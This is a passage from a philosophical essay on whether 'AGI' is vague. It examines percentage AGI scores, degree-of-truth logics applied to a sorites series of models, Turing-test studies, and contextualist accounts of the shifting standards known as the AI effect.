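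Suppose such a program did exist, and it put the line at 70.3. Kerr and Scharp expect people to distrust an answer like this unless they understand the reasons for it, so they add an "Explain Answer" button that runs a second program. One existing method, SHAP, estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. For Astra, it might show that breadth counted for a lot and the need for supervision for little. Microsoft's lawyers would then ask why supervision should count for so little, and the only answer available would be that people talk that way.

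## Scoring AGI as a percentage: does it measure degrees of truth?

Epistemicists must say that Microsoft's lawyers wanted a line that exists but that nobody can find. Most people find it more natural to say that a system can be partly AGI, or nearer to it than the last one. Degree theorists build a logic on this idea, and since October 2025 there has been a percentage score for AGI that seems to suit their theory.

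### How the score works

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, one of its 33 authors, attacked Huang's announcement a year later. The paper takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests correlate, and which most major intelligence tests now follow. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

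| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

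Each ability is divided into weighted parts. General knowledge, for example, is made up of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. Memory retrieval has six points for producing ideas and names fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four of the six and none of the four. One of the ten points for speed is for drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

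"A Definition of AGI" describes tasks and gives sample questions, but it has no fixed test. Anyone can grade a system, and two graders may reach different totals. The paper's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would score 100% within a year of publication.

"A Definition of AGI" says that a score of 100% "signifies AGI", which is stricter than its definition sounds. By the paper's own account, a full score represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, not just someone with a degree. A deaf historian would lose nearly all the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. If the line is 100%, some people who are clearly well-educated adults fall below it.

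It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. Companies make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it very long documents to read each time, and for its mistakes by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent because he has a calculator. A model that keeps good notes might therefore get several points for memory under DeepMind's approach and none under Hendrycks's.

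### Averages that let strengths make up for weaknesses

Adding up the points lets a system make up for one weakness with several strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts, and point out that a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store memories, could still score 90%. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable.

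*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize uneven scores to increasing degrees. Its ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the total in the table. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes unevenness more, gives 0%. Fourati averages the results over the range from the ordinary to the harmonic mean and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

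The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati counts a zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its mean exactly 0%. Fourati avoids this by counting a zero as a tiny positive number. Using one millionth of full marks gives his 16%, but using one thousandth would give about 31%.

He argues that 24% is a fairer figure than 58% because GPT-5's best version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. But that percentage counts solved puzzles, and GPT-5 scored much higher on other tests. His better argument is that a mind without memory is crippled however well it does mathematics. That supports some penalty for unevenness but doesn't show how large it should be.

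The percentage scores are competing measures of how much general ability a system has. None of them by itself measures how true it is that the system is AGI.

### DeepMind's levels and Brockman's 70 to 80%

DeepMind's ranking of AGI systems is older and coarser. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform and separates "narrow" systems from "general" ones. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", roughly as good as an unskilled person, and systems of about 2024 ranked no higher than that.

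The levels give only an order. "Expert" is above "Competent", but it makes no sense to ask whether "Expert" is twice as far from "Emerging" as "Competent" is. The order also covers only performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality as well.

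The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists "Focus on the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint" among the principles behind the levels. Others have chosen an endpoint anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean the "Competent" level, while Forrester counts even the lowest of its own four stages as AGI. The same machine can therefore count as AGI on one scale but not on another with similar labels, and the labels give no reason for drawing the line at one rung rather than the next.

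Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, one of the people who coined "AGI", now propose scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties. They would give the same tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of adults the system beats on each faculty. They describe one system that is above the median on all ten and another at the 99th percentile on all ten, but do not say that either would be AGI.

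Greg Brockman gave a percentage for AGI without specifying a scale. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from earlier in 2026, Kantrowitz asked him whether he agreed with Huang that AGI had been achieved. Brockman asked in return, "where do you draw the cut line?", and called the matter more of a vibe than a science. When Kantrowitz concluded that Brockman was not there yet, Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there," and added that this was by his own definition.

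Brockman's figure of 70 to 80% could mean at least four things: that existing systems have that share of the required abilities, that OpenAI has done that share of the work, that he is 70 to 80% confident that AGI has arrived, or that "this is AGI" is true to degree 0.7 or 0.8. R&D World took it as an estimate of how close AGI is, and his next sentence, "So I think we're quite close", supports that reading. These percentages can easily differ. For example, a builder who has finished 75% of a bridge may be certain that nobody can cross it yet.

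### An amount is not a degree of truth

The degree to which "he is tall" is true depends on a man's height, but it is a different quantity. A boy of 100 cm is 57% as tall as a man of 175 cm, yet it is not 57% true that he is tall. Although men of 200 cm and 210 cm differ in height, both are completely tall. The supervaluationist Rosanna Keefe makes this point against degree theorists, arguing that comparisons such as "taller than" show that people have different amounts of height, not that sentences have different amounts of truth.

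The same goes for GPT-5's 57%. To get from a score to a degree of truth, one needs a function, and the function has to say which scores are clear cases and which are clear non-cases. Here are two, each with an even rise between its ends:

- Generous: "this is AGI" is completely false up to 20% and completely true from 80%.
- Strict: it is completely false up to 50% and completely true only at 100%.

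| Score | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (GPT-4) | 0.12 | 0 |
| 57% (GPT-5) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.90 |

So "GPT-5 is AGI" is more true than false on one function and nearly false on the other, although both start from the same 57%. More tests of GPT-5 would not help us choose between the functions, because the choice depends on what "AGI" means.

Using the score itself as the degree of truth is a third possible function, but not a very good one. A pocket calculator might get one point for doing sums quickly, and it would then be slightly true that the calculator is AGI. A fourth possibility is to take "100% signifies AGI" literally, in which case it is simply false that GPT-5 is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition in much this way and concludes that the systems of 2025 do not pass, because they would have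 to match the adult across the whole profile. On that reading, the percentage measures progress towards a sharp line rather than a degree of truth.

### The rules for combining degrees

Degree theories grew out of work on many-valued logic by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz in the 1920s, and out of Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets of 1965, which things can belong to in part. Joseph Goguen, a computer scientist, applied Zadeh's idea to the heap paradox in 1969, in *The Logic of Inexact Concepts*. Kenton Machina's *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, from 1976, defended a version based on Łukasiewicz's rules. If P is true to degree *p* and Q to degree *q*, the rules are:

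| Sentence | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Not P | 1 − *p* |
| P and Q | The lower of *p* and *q* |
| P or Q | The higher of *p* and *q* |
| If P, then Q | 1 if *q* is at least as high as *p*, otherwise 1 − *p* + *q* |

If the only degrees of truth are 0 and 1, these rules are the same as those of classical logic. The last rule is the most important here. An "if" sentence is completely true when its second half is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between the two halves. A general statement, such as "every model is AGI", is as true as its least true instance.

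Now take twenty models. The first scores 43% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, each scores three points more than the one before, and the twentieth scores 100%. The strict function gives these degrees:

| Model | Score | "It is AGI" | "It is not AGI" | "If the previous model is not AGI, neither is this one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 49% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
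| 5 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 76% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

The sorites argument starts from "model 1 is not AGI", which is completely true, and adds nineteen premises of the form "if model n is not AGI, then model n+1 is not AGI". Two of these are completely true, one is true to degree 0.96 and sixteen to degree 0.94, so none looks worth rejecting. But their shortfalls from complete truth, one of 0.04 and sixteen of 0.06, add up to 1, and the conclusion that model 20 is not AGI is completely false.

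This explains better than the other theories why the argument is persuasive. We accept each step because it is nearly true, and we are used to treating nearly true statements as true. That does little harm in an argument of two or three steps.

Degree theorists still have to say whether the fault is in the premises or in the reasoning. If a valid argument is one whose conclusion is completely true whenever its premises are, the argument is valid but some premises are not completely true. Machina's stricter standard requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise, and modus ponens fails that standard. For example, "model 4 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.96 and "if model 4 is not AGI, then model 5 is not AGI" to degree 0.94, but the conclusion, "model 5 is not AGI", is true only to degree 0.90.

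Goguen used multiplication where Łukasiewicz used addition and subtraction. When the second half of an "if" sentence is less true than the first, his rule divides the second half's degree of truth by the first's. The result is the proportion of truth that the step keeps. If all nineteen steps kept 94%, the conclusion would still be true to about degree 0.31. Applied to the table, his rule makes the early premises nearly true, but the step from model 18 to model 19 is true only to degree 0.5, and the last step is completely false. This is hard to reconcile with the last two models looking as alike as any other neighboring pair.

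### Half-true contradictions

The most common objection is that when a sentence such as "Astra is AGI" is half true, these rules make the contradiction "Astra is AGI and it is not" half true too. They also make "Astra is AGI or it is not" only half true.

The "if" rule gives worse results. The improved copy of Astra scores 0.52 to Astra's 0.50. "Astra is AGI" is true to degree 0.50 and "the improved copy is not AGI" to degree 0.48, so the rule makes "If Astra is AGI, the improved copy is not" true to degree 0.98. Nobody who understood that sentence would accept it. The rules use only the two sentences' degrees of truth, which don't show how the sentences are connected.

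Some degree theorists answer that people do say "it is and it isn't" about borderline cases. That helps with the contradiction, but people don't commonly say that if a system is AGI, a better one is not.

Dorothy Edgington avoided the problem in *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997). She called her degrees verities and made them behave like probabilities. "Not" works as before, but the verity of "P and Q" is now the verity of P multiplied by the verity Q would have if P were counted as true. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI has to count the improved copy as AGI too, so "Astra is AGI and the copy is not" gets 0.5 times 0, which is 0. Contradictions always get 0, and "Astra is AGI or it is not" always gets 1.

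Edgington's rule also does better with combinations of different qualities. Her example used balls that are red and small to varying degrees, but the same point applies to AI systems. Suppose one system is general to degree 1 and autonomous to degree 0.5, and another is general to degree 0.5 and autonomous to degree 0.5. By Łukasiewicz's rule, both are "general and autonomous" to degree 0.5, though the first is clearly the better candidate. If the two qualities are unconnected, Edgington's rule gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.25.

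She can keep classical logic. In a classically valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 cannot exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Reasoning from a few nearly true premises is therefore safe, but the series of twenty models has just enough premises for the conclusion to be completely false.

Edgington's theory agrees with supervaluationism that "some model in the series is the first AGI" is completely true. For each neighbouring pair, the statement that the earlier model is not AGI and the later one is has a verity of at most 0.06. Exactly one such pair must exist, so these verities add up to 1, which is the verity of the whole sentence. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, the sentence is only as true as its truest instance, that model 11 is not AGI and model 12 is, which is true to degree 0.52.

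This invites the objection already made against supervaluationists, that an "or" statement can be completely true when each of its parts is almost completely false. It is also unclear what verities measure. Probabilities concern a fact that one does not know, but Edgington denies that there is any such fact about a borderline case. A verity could be the share of admissible precisifications on which a sentence is true. If the possible cutoffs are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, GPT-5 passes 14% of them, the same figure the strict function gives. But one then has to justify spreading the cutoffs evenly.

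### Close cases and exact numbers

Nicholas Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) defines a word as vague if, whenever two things are very close in the respects that matter to the word, the claims that it applies to them are very close in truth. "Model 11 is AGI" and "model 12 is AGI" should therefore differ only slightly in truth. Smith thinks we accept tolerance because we confuse it with this principle. He also thinks only degrees of truth can satisfy the principle, since a jump from false to true somewhere in the series would make the claims about two very similar models differ greatly in truth.

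He keeps the simple rules for "not", "and" and "or", and reads "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q", but changes the test for validity. An argument is now valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever all its premises are more than half true. Every classically valid argument passes this test. A contradiction can be at most half true, so it never meets the condition for premises.

In the series of twenty models, Smith's reading of "if" makes the premises near both ends very true and those in the middle about half true. Only the premise from model 11 to model 12 falls below half, with a degree of 0.48. The argument is valid, but that premise is not true enough. This may seem to give the halfway mark too much importance, since the solution depends entirely on one step that looks like all the others.

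Another old objection is that degrees of truth are more exact than the words they describe. It seems wrong to replace a hidden line at 70% with a hidden fact that "GPT-5 is AGI" is true to degree 0.14 rather than 0.15. The strict function also keeps an exact threshold, since it starts to rise at exactly 50%.

Edgington regarded the numbers as a theoretical tool that need not match anything exact in how people use words, much as weather forecasters draw the edge of a storm as a thin line without believing that the storm has one. Smith answers that the way people use a word does not select one function. Many functions fit it equally well, so the strict and the generous one may both be acceptable, and there is no further fact about which gives GPT-5's real degree. Smith takes this idea from supervaluationism, but his functions assign degrees, and he does not define a further notion of truth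 on all of them. His answer fits how people use "AGI", but it does not give GPT-5 a single score.

### Can one number rank every system?

Any theory that puts all degrees of truth on one line from 0 to 1 implies that any two sentences can be compared. On such a theory, "GPT-5 is AGI" must be truer than, less true than or exactly as true as "the flood was a catastrophe", but nobody knows how to find out which.

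The difficulty exists within AGI too. Suppose a system scored 50% on every ability. GPT-5 is ahead of it by the ordinary average, 57 to 50, but far behind by the geometric mean. The choice of average determines which system is nearer to AGI, whichever function one applies to the totals.

Goguen allowed for this by letting degrees form a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Brian Weatherson has since worked out a theory of vagueness that uses "truer than" without numbers and also allows for pairs that cannot be ranked. This fits the evidence about the models quite well. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so "GPT-5 is AGI" is at least as true as "GPT-4 is AGI", whatever weights one uses. There may be no ranking between GPT-5 and the even system. But a degree theorist who gives up numbers can no longer add up the losses in the sorites argument, and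 so has to explain the argument's appeal in some other way.

### Reporting a degree instead of a verdict

A degree theorist would advise both sides in a dispute over arrival to say how true it is that AGI has arrived, instead of asking whether it has. Suppose Astra scored 75% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The generous function would make "AGI has arrived" true to degree 0.92, and the strict one would make it true to degree 0.50. Huang's flat "AGI has arrived" would then be an exaggeration under both functions, though a small one under the generous function, and a flat denial would be at least as wrong. A sensible report would include the ten scores and the function used, because 0.92 and 0.50 look like conflicting measurements even though the two sides may agree on every test result.

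Treating "AGI has arrived" as true to a degree has advantages. A new release that scores two points higher changes the answer by only a few hundredths, so no company gains much by calling its latest model the one that crossed the line. The answer to "When did AGI arrive?" becomes a curve, and a bet on it could pay out in part. Degrees can also be combined with ordinary uncertainty. Smith has proposed that one's confidence in a vague statement should equal its expected degree of truth. On this view, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a clear AGI by 2030, a 50% chance to a system that is AGI to degree 0.4, and a 20% chance to nothing of the kind should be 50% confident that there will be AGI by then.

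But much of what people wanted to use the word "AGI" for requires a yes or a no. OpenAI and Microsoft could have written a contract under which rights ended when "this is AGI" became true to degree 0.8. That happens at a score of 68% on the generous function and 90% on the strict one, so the lawyers would still have argued about where the line falls. A government that wants to impose a rule once AGI exists has the same problem, as does a speaker who wants to know how high the degree must be before she may say "this is AGI". If 0.9 is enough and 0.89 is not, that cutoff is no easier to justify than a sharp line between AGI and non-AGI.

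A speaker who gives a degree without a published function also commits to very little. Almost no test result could have refuted Brockman's "70-80%", since nobody knew what he would have counted as 60%. Critics can at least deny a plain "AGI has arrived", as Marcus did within hours. Anybody can check Hendrycks and colleagues' 57% by repeating the tasks, but they would confirm only the score and would still have to decide for themselves how to get from it to the word "AGI".

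## Moving standards for machine intelligence and the AI effect

A percentage score can track progress towards AGI only if the requirements for full marks stay the same. People's requirements for machine intelligence have changed several times since the 1950s, often soon after a machine met them. Contextualists seem to have a good explanation for this, because they think the boundary of a vague word moves with the situation. If they are right, people who applied different standards at different times might all have been correct.

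### From Turing to chess

When Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950, he predicted that by the end of the century an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He also expected usage and educated opinion to have changed so much by then that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

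In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have got to the heart of human thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics replied that it had won by brute force, searching vast numbers of positions. Researchers had also treated reading print and recognising speech as central problems of AI, but people came to see both as ordinary engineering once programs did them reliably.

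The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, as an "odd paradox" in which AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the slogan that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said that his remark had been about intelligence rather than AI.

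A field's solved problems can move to other departments without anyone changing their mind about what intelligence is, and Marvin Minsky noticed this happening in AI. By 2008, the software company Stottler Henke had an online glossary that used "AI effect" in roughly this sense, for AI techniques that go unnoticed inside ordinary products. Only the other sense, in which people revise their idea of intelligence, is relevant to vagueness.

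Most of the evidence for that revision is anecdotal. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a closely related idea and found that people who had just learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This is what one would expect if people defend a special place for humanity, but it isn't direct evidence about standards for intelligence, because someone can think humour is essential to being human without thinking it essential to intelligence.

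### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in its original three-party form. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each round, a questioner used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After at most five minutes, the questioner had to say which was the person. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the questioner chose the machine.

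| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s program with fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. Questioners judged GPT-4.5 with this persona to be human significantly more often than they did the real people, but neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama passed reliably without it.

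Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if questioners could do no better than guess. Turing forecast a less demanding result, in which questioners would be right at most 70% of the time and so would pick the machine in at least 30% of games. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked in more than 30% of games overall, though in just under 30% among the undergraduates. Turing never proposed 30% as a pass mark, however. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with an easier version, in which each questioner talked to a single partner. People took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. So whether a system passes depends partly on which version of the game, and which pass mark, one takes to be Turing's.

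The questioners' methods suggest how much their expectations of machines had changed since 1950. Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but in 2025 questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. Some questioners judged ELIZA human because they thought no modern AI would be so rude.

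The questioners had to find the human, and by 2025 knowing a lot was a sign of being a machine, so none of this means that they had a new idea of intelligence. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

### The Nature comment and the charge of redefinition

The 73% figure appears in the opening of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They think clear cases are enough to work with, since people plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

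Chen and colleagues compare AI systems with three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson sets out in a report for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires results such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They believe that the best language models have reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third because very few people reach it. They also reject demands that a system have a body, have its own goals or never make mistakes. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought less of his intelligence for it.

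Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition covers almost everything people can do cognitively, while the reply about bodies leaves out tasks that need motor control. Tim Maudlin used an old thought experiment about an enormous table that lists a good answer to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up its answers would behave perfectly without being at all intelligent, so he thinks it matters how a system produces its behaviour. If he is right, learning how a machine works can be a good reason to stop calling it intelligent.

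Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of "AGI". The term, they say, originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and recent writers have weakened it to mean good results on tests. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they show people, and can do it with new photographs, but nobody infers that they reason abstractly.

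The historical charge is only partly fair. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, where the phrase first appeared, already described such machines partly by their use in industrial and military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Practical definitions are as old as the phrase. Chen and colleagues treat test scores as evidence that a system can do most of what people do, not as part of their definition, and Marcus and his co-authors think the evidence is poor. Much of this dispute would remain even if both sides adopted the same definition.

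Each side also accuses the other of moving the standard. Chen and colleagues believe that sceptics demand more of machines than of people, while Marcus and colleagues suspect that commercial interests have lowered the standard. Turing's forecast about language has not come true for general intelligence, since anyone who says a machine has it can still expect to be contradicted.

### Contexts that change with each answer

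Contextualist theories differ on what moves a vague word's boundary. In Hans Kamp's theory, the boundary moves with the context, which is just a set of sentences that contain the word and that speakers have already accepted as true.

On Kamp's account, a speaker who considers "if model 14 is not AGI, then model 15 is not AGI" first adds the "if" half to the context and then judges the other half, so each step of the paradox comes out true. But "every such step is true" comes out false, because a context that contained both this claim and the clear cases would make some sentence both true and false. Kamp therefore has to give "every" an unusual meaning, on which a general statement can be false although each of its instances is true.

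Diana Raffman looks instead at the speaker's psychology. In *Vagueness without paradox* (1994) she imagined fifty patches running from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. Any two neighbours look the same colour when judged as a pair, but a person who judges the patches one at a time must at some point stop saying "red". Raffman suggests that the person's whole way of classifying the patches then flips, much as a drawing of a cube can suddenly seem to face the other way. Someone who stops at patch 27 now counts patch 26 as orange too, despite having called it red a moment ago, and so never puts the two patches in different categories at the same time.

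Raffman tested this idea with two psychologists from Ohio State University. According to U of T Mississauga's *Out of the blue*, they showed people coloured patches that ran from clear blue to clear green, and asked them to label each one blue, green or borderline. As soon as a person switched from "blue" to "green", the experimenters showed the previous patch again. People now called it green, though they had called it blue a few seconds earlier. Psychologists call this hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in whatever state it has entered.

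Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis by comparing the switching points of people who start at opposite ends of a series. With hysteresis, people who start from blue should call more of the series "blue" than people who start from green. They mainly found the reverse, which they call enhanced contrast, where people switched away from their starting colour early. Raffman (2017), in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, reports both patterns and stresses that only the order of judging had changed, not the patches or the lighting.

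The two patterns make opposite predictions about AI. Hysteresis would lead people who have said "not AGI" at every release for years to go on saying it about a system that a newcomer would accept. Conffab's blog post *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) similarly suggests that almost everyone, researchers included, would have called the newest systems intelligent if shown them in November 2022. If enhanced contrast dominated, long-time followers should be the first to say "AGI". Neither prediction is safe, because nobody can see at a glance whether a system is AGI, and Hyde and Raffman (2018) concede in *Notes to Sorites Paradox* that even a word like "old" or "rich" might not behave like a colour word.

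### Interests and permissions

Delia Graff Fara thought the boundary of a vague word depends on what is significant to the speaker. In an example quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is choosing a cherry tree for the yard. Telling apart two trees of nearly the same height takes more effort than it is worth, so she treats them as the same for her purposes, and if one is tall, so is the other. Fara still believed there is a sharp boundary at each moment, but it shifts with the speaker's attention, so it is never between the two trees the speaker is comparing.

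Fara's version of contextualism gives the neatest explanation of the AI effect. If "intelligent" works for machines the way "expensive" does on her account, it means having significantly more mental ability than one expects of machines. A machine that played chess at champion level would have far exceeded that norm in 1958, but today a phone can do it. A price that was high fifty years ago can be a bargain now, even though "expensive" still means the same thing. Perhaps playing chess well likewise stopped making a machine intelligent without any change in the meaning of "intelligent".

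Stewart Shapiro's version gives speakers more freedom. He holds that a vague word's meaning and the facts together settle the clear cases, and that competent speakers can go either way on the rest. Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, explains this kind of theory using a conversational scoreboard. If someone says that Fred is tall and nobody objects, "Fred is tall" goes on the scoreboard. So does "Floyd is tall", if Floyd is barely shorter than Fred, and anything inconsistent with these statements comes off. In borderline cases, a statement that is made and accepted becomes true for the purposes of that conversation.

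On this view, Huang's announcement was an attempt to add "AGI has arrived" to the conversational score. If Astra was a borderline case, AGI had arrived in the conversation for readers who went along with him, but not for those who objected. Speakers may decide only borderline cases, so nobody could do the same with a pocket calculator.

Raffman has since moved closer to this position. In her later theory, a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places even in one fully specified context. One speaker may stop calling people old at 67 and another at 65 without either making a mistake. The most common objection is that truth then still varies after one has fixed the speaker, the purpose and the standard.

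### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar view mathematically. He defines whether a system is AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. He calls strong claims of AGI that leave these out "not false but undefined".

Suppose a system scores 90% on office work and 20% on unfamiliar games, and that AGI requires an average of 80%. If office work makes up 95% of the tasks, the system averages 86.5% and qualifies. If the two kinds of task are equally common, it averages 55% and doesn't. Neither mixture is neutral. Majumdar argues that people aren't a neutral benchmark either, because their abilities fit the tasks they face in their own surroundings and culture.

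He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's claim to be AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as small. If a change replaces 2% of the tasks, the average can fall by at most two points, so a system scoring 86.5% would still qualify. But if a change slightly rewords every task, it may look trivial and the system may still fail all of them.

A contextualist would agree that the meaning of "AGI" depends on context, but would doubt that a claim is undefined just because it leaves the context unstated. "It is raining" doesn't mention a place, but listeners easily supply one. Similarly, people discussing the replacement of office staff already have a rough mixture of tasks in mind. Misunderstandings arise when the audience is somewhere else or reading ten years later. Majumdar's demand to write everything down is good advice for those cases.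 It also removes the vagueness, because once the tasks, weights and pass mark are exact, a system either qualifies or does not.

### Contextualism against its rivals

The AI effect also has explanations that do not depend on contextualism. People may have learned that chess was poor evidence of general intelligence, the word "intelligent" may have changed its meaning, or critics may have changed the standard because it suited them.

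If the AI effect is explained by learning, neither the word's meaning nor the standard for applying it has to change. Suppose somebody in 1958 gives a 10% chance that a certain future machine will be generally intelligent. He thinks a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of playing champion-level chess, and any other machine only a 5% chance. If the machine beats the champion, he should raise his estimate from 10% to 67%. Then he learns that a program built only for chess can play just as well. He raises the 5% to 90%, and his estimate that the machine is generally intelligent returns to 10%. He has only corrected a mistake about what chess requires, though to an onlooker he seems to have raised his standard for intelligence.

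| Explanation | What people would say about the old verdict | What should change their verdict on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | It was right in that setting | A different setting or expectation |
| Learning | It was a mistake | Finding out how the machine does it |
| Change of meaning | The word meant something else | Nothing, short of learning the older usage |
| Advantage | Whatever suits them | A change in who gains |

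An experiment could help distinguish contextualism, learning, advantage and a change of meaning as explanations for these moving standards. Researchers could describe the same machine to several groups and ask whether it is intelligent. They would tell one group that machines have done such things for decades, tell another that a simple method with no wider use is enough to do them, and offer a third a bonus if an independent panel declared the machine unintelligent. Lower ratings in the first group alone would favour contextualism. Lower ratings in the second alone would favour learning, and lower ratings in the third alone would favour advantage. A difference between generations that persisted in all three groups would suggest that the meaning of "intelligent" has changed.

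Such an experiment would have to separate learning that machines can do something from learning how they do it. The historical record doesn't allow this, because people usually learned both at about the same time. Still, chess provides some evidence that people learned something rather than changed what they meant by "intelligent". If the word had changed so that chess no longer counted, people should have stopped calling grandmasters intelligent, but they haven't. One would expect this double standard if chess skill is good evidence of other abilities in people and poor evidence in machines. Fara's followers can also explain it, by saying that people and machines have different norms.

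Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim about what kind of thought chess requires is harder for contextualists to explain. Deep Blue made the claim look wrong, and calling it true in the context of 1958 would imply that they made no error, when they seem to have made one. Shapiro's version of contextualism has a further difficulty, since it lets speakers reclassify only borderline cases, and few people in 1958 would have considered a champion chess machine a borderline case.

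Accusing someone of changing the standard for their own advantage is easier than proving it, partly because both sides have incentives to change it. A critic who has predicted failure for years would rather not concede, and a company that sells AI would like the bar to be low. A list of tasks that both sides agree on beforehand, like the one Marcus and Brundage drew up, protects against both incentives, but it doesn't allow for what people learn later. If a system did eight of the ten tasks by some narrow trick, it would be reasonable to reconsider the standard, though doing so would look exactly like bad faith.

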